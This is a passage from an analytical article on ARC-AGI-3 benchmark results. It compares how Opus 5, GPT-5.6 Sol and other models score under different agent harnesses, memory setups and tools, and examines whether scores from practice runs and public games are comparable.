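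Google's Argon gained almost 48 points from the adapter, more than GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, so lost memory in the Standard harness does not affect only OpenAI's models. The three models differed much less in the share of their missing points that they recovered, which was 88% for Fable 5.2, 95% for Argon and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 gained the fewest points mainly because it was missing the fewest to begin with.

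Smaller and cheaper models still do badly. For example, ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. In the separate prize competition, where programs have to run offline, the winning team, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

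ARC Prize has apparently not retested either of the July models. Its table, which runs to 20 November, still shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Opus 5. For newer models with two known scores, the table shows the Provider Adapter score, so testing either July model with that harness would probably have changed its entry. The table also lists "GPT-6.1 Sol" at 96.37%, but that is a later model.

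Cost alone is unlikely to explain why ARC Prize didn't test Sol and Opus 5 with the adapter. Sol's official run cost close to $20,000, and the adapter made Astra cheaper to test at every effort level. Running both models with it would probably have cost a small fraction of what ARC Prize spent on its twelve Astra runs, and would have produced scores for both on the same unpublished games with their memory intact.

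## Scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 inside full agent programs

Outside developers have built programs that give Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 far more help than OpenAI's two settings do, but have run them only on the 25 public games. In these programs, a model can save files, search a record of its past moves or run code. Most of the programs score close to 100% with either model.

*VISTA* also calculates Opus 5's average score on the public games, which was missing from July's comparison. ARC Prize had reported a score for each game but no total. The average is 40.7%, which Opus 5 reached in the Standard harness at high effort. Sol scored 38.3% on the same games at max effort and with its memory intact. The 2.4-point gap is less than the value of one game, so the two scores are about level, but only Sol had the extra settings.

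The new figure also allows a better estimate of Sol's score on the Semi-Private games. Opus 5's verified score there is 30.2%, which is 10.5 points below its public score. Subtracting 10.5 points from Sol's public score of 38.3% gives about 28%, and so does applying the ratio between Opus 5's two scores. The estimate still relies on a single model, but Opus 5's public score is close to Sol's. Previously, only weaker models were available for comparison.

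### Three kinds of help

A harness can keep the model's earlier reasoning, as OpenAI's did for Sol. It can add tools that would be just as useful for other work, such as files, a search command or the ability to run Python code. It can also add knowledge of the games, such as advice on how to play them or notes from earlier attempts.

What a score measures depends on the kind of help the model gets. A model that only keeps its reasoning still has to do everything itself. A model with Python can use a search algorithm to find a 50-move route it couldn't plan alone, but it has to work out the game's rules first. A model given knowledge of the games has less to work out, and working out the rules is what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. In the extreme case, ARC Prize's replay program scores 100% without working out any rules.

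ARC Prize also warns that success on games a harness designer has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, and cites the Duke harness as evidence. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but didn't help on bp35. But according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hired researchers built their harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 may have been new to them too. If it was, the tr87 result shows that a harness can help on some unseen games.

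The failure on bp35, which is hard for people too, may also have had more to do with the model. In *VISTA*, Opus 5 and Sol both finish it with about 20% fewer actions than the human baseline, and the harness contains no advice about bp35.

### A log that the model can search

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler program, also from Duke. After every action, the program adds an entry to a text file with the action number, the level, the attempt, the score, the model's plan, the action and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes anything. The model searches the file with text searches or Python code, so it can use a log of 320,000 lines while reading only a small part of it.

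Unlike visible notes and compaction, this doesn't require choosing in advance what to keep. If a block the model touched on move 12 turns out to matter on move 200, the model can go back and look at that earlier move.

GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% with ordinary coding tools and 41.2% when the program added the log. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the average gain was 18 points. The log was much less useful without code. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%.

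The paper's main claim about cost is that PRO-LONG uses 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than WorldModeler, a GPT-5.5 program that builds a simulation of each game, and 4.2 times fewer than Schema, which uses Claude models. These were the strongest earlier programs, and PRO-LONG scored two to four points lower than both. Billed tokens are weighted by price, so rereading stored text counts for much less than writing new text. With a limit of 2,000 actions per game, Fable 5 later reached 94.6% for about $1,500, or 97.4% after Fox and colleagues reran some games and kept the better result.

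PRO-LONG mostly provides general tools, but its instructions also include some knowledge of the games. They explain that a higher score means a completed level and that most games limit the number of steps. They also suggest grouping cells into objects and testing which might be the player, walls or goals. ARC Prize's own prompt contains none of this. ARC Prize, which provided computing credits for the research, later ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

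### Opus 5 in Strands Agents' program: 99.95%

Strands Agents built its program on PRO-LONG, using its own open-source toolkit for AI agents. One round of play works like this:

1. The program saves the latest board as text in `current_board.txt` and adds it to the history in `logs.txt`.
2. If no planned moves are left, it calls Opus 5.
3. Opus 5 searches the history, writes and runs scripts, and checks what they return.
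4. Opus 5 writes its next moves to a file called `actions.json`.
5. The program checks the list, makes the moves and records the results, including any mistakes.

Opus 5 completed every level this way and wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game. It never saw an image of the board.

The published code creates a new agent for every round, so Opus 5 seems to start each round without its earlier conversation or private reasoning and has to reconstruct what it knows from the files. Sol played badly in the Standard harness after losing its reasoning, but it had neither a complete record nor code to search one. Opus 5's near-perfect score suggests that a complete record and code to search it can make up for the lost reasoning.

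Strands Agents presents this as the same minimal harness that developers use in their products. But the code also loads a set of tools named after PRO-LONG, so the run was at least partly adapted to the benchmark. If the program kept PRO-LONG's instructions too, Opus 5 received their hints about the games.

ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which adds no tools. The post wrongly says Astra needed a "custom harness" to reach 99.99%. Astra earned its score on unpublished games, so the result was harder to achieve than 99.95% on public ones.

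### GPT-5.6 in Agno's program: 100% after practice

In August, Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, reported a perfect score for Sol. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a program in which the model writes a manual for each game as it plays. In one manual, the model noted that clicking a red block reverses gravity and uses up the block, and it corrected an earlier note about a hazard.

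Sol scored 96.2% and completed 180 of the 183 levels on its first run through the games, which Bedi calls the "cold" run. The two 100% scores come from "warm" runs, in which Sol started with the manuals from its earlier runs of the same games. Bedi says this only in the disclaimers near the end of the article.

A warm run is a different test because the human baseline comes from people on their first attempt. In a warm run, Sol starts with many of the rules already worked out, and the actions it used to discover them don't count. Its first warm run took 7,891 actions, after a cold run of 9,422. The two runs total 17,313 actions, slightly more than the 17,135 in the human baselines for all 25 games.

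Practice didn't help every time. Another warm run scored 94.8%, lower than the cold one.

The manuals helped weaker models much more. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.3% on its own and 96.4% with Sol's manuals. Bedi argues that the manuals pass on understanding rather than stored solutions, since Gemini still got stuck on level 6 of the game lf52. Even if he is right, a first-time player doesn't have that understanding of the game.

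Agno's scoreboard also lists Opus 5 with Sol's manuals at 59.1%, against Sol's 100%. The Opus 5 run was still in progress, with 122 levels completed, so its score can't be used to compare the two models.

Bedi calls the scores verified because Agno sent the recorded moves through ARC Prize's server and received an official scorecard. The scorecard confirms that the moves earn the score, but it doesn't show how the agent found them and isn't equivalent to a test run by ARC Prize.

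### Both models in the same program

Two university teams ran both models through all the public games in the same program. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets a model write a Python simulation of the game or ask a second agent to write one. The model can check the simulation against its recorded moves and search it for a route to the goal. Opus 5 and Sol both scored 100%.

*VISTA*, from MIT, gives the model pictures instead of a simulation. The program stores every frame, and the model can reopen old ones, enlarge part of a frame or read exact colours. Opus 5 scored 100% and Sol 99%. Sol lost points only in the game ls20, where it took 1,135 actions compared with a human baseline of 776.

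NVIDIA also reports 100% for Opus 5, in a coding agent called AVO that it had previously used to speed up software for its chips. AVO keeps its memory between sessions, and a supervisor program steps in when the agent stops making progress. NVIDIA writes in its subtitle that the system took Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but warns in the article that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, partly because the 30% comes from the Semi-Private games.

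The table shows the public-set scores and the kind of help behind each:

| Harness | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Help given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 40.7% | 13.3% | visible replies carried forward |
| OpenAI | not tested | 38.3% | the model's own reasoning, compaction |
| *VISTA* | 100% | 99% | memory and general tools |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 100% | 100% | memory and tools, adapted to the format of the games |
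| NVIDIA | 100% | some games only | memory and general tools |
| Strands Agents | 99.95% | not tested | complete log, general tools, possibly some advice |
| Bedi, first run | not tested | 96.2% | memory and general tools |
| Bedi, later runs | unfinished | 94.8% to 100% | the same, plus knowledge of these games |

Of the harnesses other than ARC Prize's own, OpenAI's gave the least help and is the only one that clearly meets Chollet's condition that the settings be general and open to every API user.

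Strands Agents, Agno and NVIDIA were promoting their own software, and OpenAI sells Sol and the API features it tested. The university teams had no such product and got similar scores, which makes the companies' near-perfect results easier to believe.

In the Standard harness, Opus 5 led Sol by 27 points on these games. With tools, the lead shrank to one point or nothing because neither model could score above 100%, but Opus 5 still played somewhat more efficiently. In Tycho, Opus 5 needed 6,641 actions and cost about $2,990, while Sol needed 7,766 and cost about $4,880. In VISTA, Opus 5 needed 7,302 actions and Sol 9,126, and Opus 5 used fewer in 19 of the 25 games. The tests were not perfectly matched, because Opus 5 ran at xhigh effort and Sol at max in both studies.

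Scores from different programs can't be used to rank models. Opus 4.8 scored just under 5% in the Standard harness but 88.5% in Tycho. Comparing the Tycho score with Opus 5's 40.7% would put the older model almost 48 points ahead of its successor.

*VISTA* also shows how Sol's score rose as the researchers added one form of help after another:

| Setup | Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% |
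| More actions and time allowed | 51.7% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes | 70.1% |
| Stored frames that Sol can reopen | 94.1% |
| Exact colour readings | 99.0% |

The jump from 13.3% to 47.3% may be another effect of memory. A picture of the board takes about 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000, so Sol's context can hold much more of the game as pictures. In the finished program, text grids worked about as well as pictures. The researchers also used Sol through Codex instead of the API, so the pictures may not account for the whole jump.

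Allowing more actions and time added only 4.3 points. So even if OpenAI dropped ARC Prize's action limit, that would probably explain only a small part of Sol's 25-point gain.

*VISTA* acknowledges that both models may have seen the public games in training, and recommends testing on private ones. Sol still scored 84.1% when the researchers redrew the games in 3D, so it must have been doing more than recognising familiar boards, though it could still have known the rules.

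By November, the public games were too easy to distinguish newer models from one another. Lehmann and colleagues tested four of these models in 48 runs, and the models completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% for about $31, roughly a hundredth of what Opus 5's perfect run had cost less than four months earlier.
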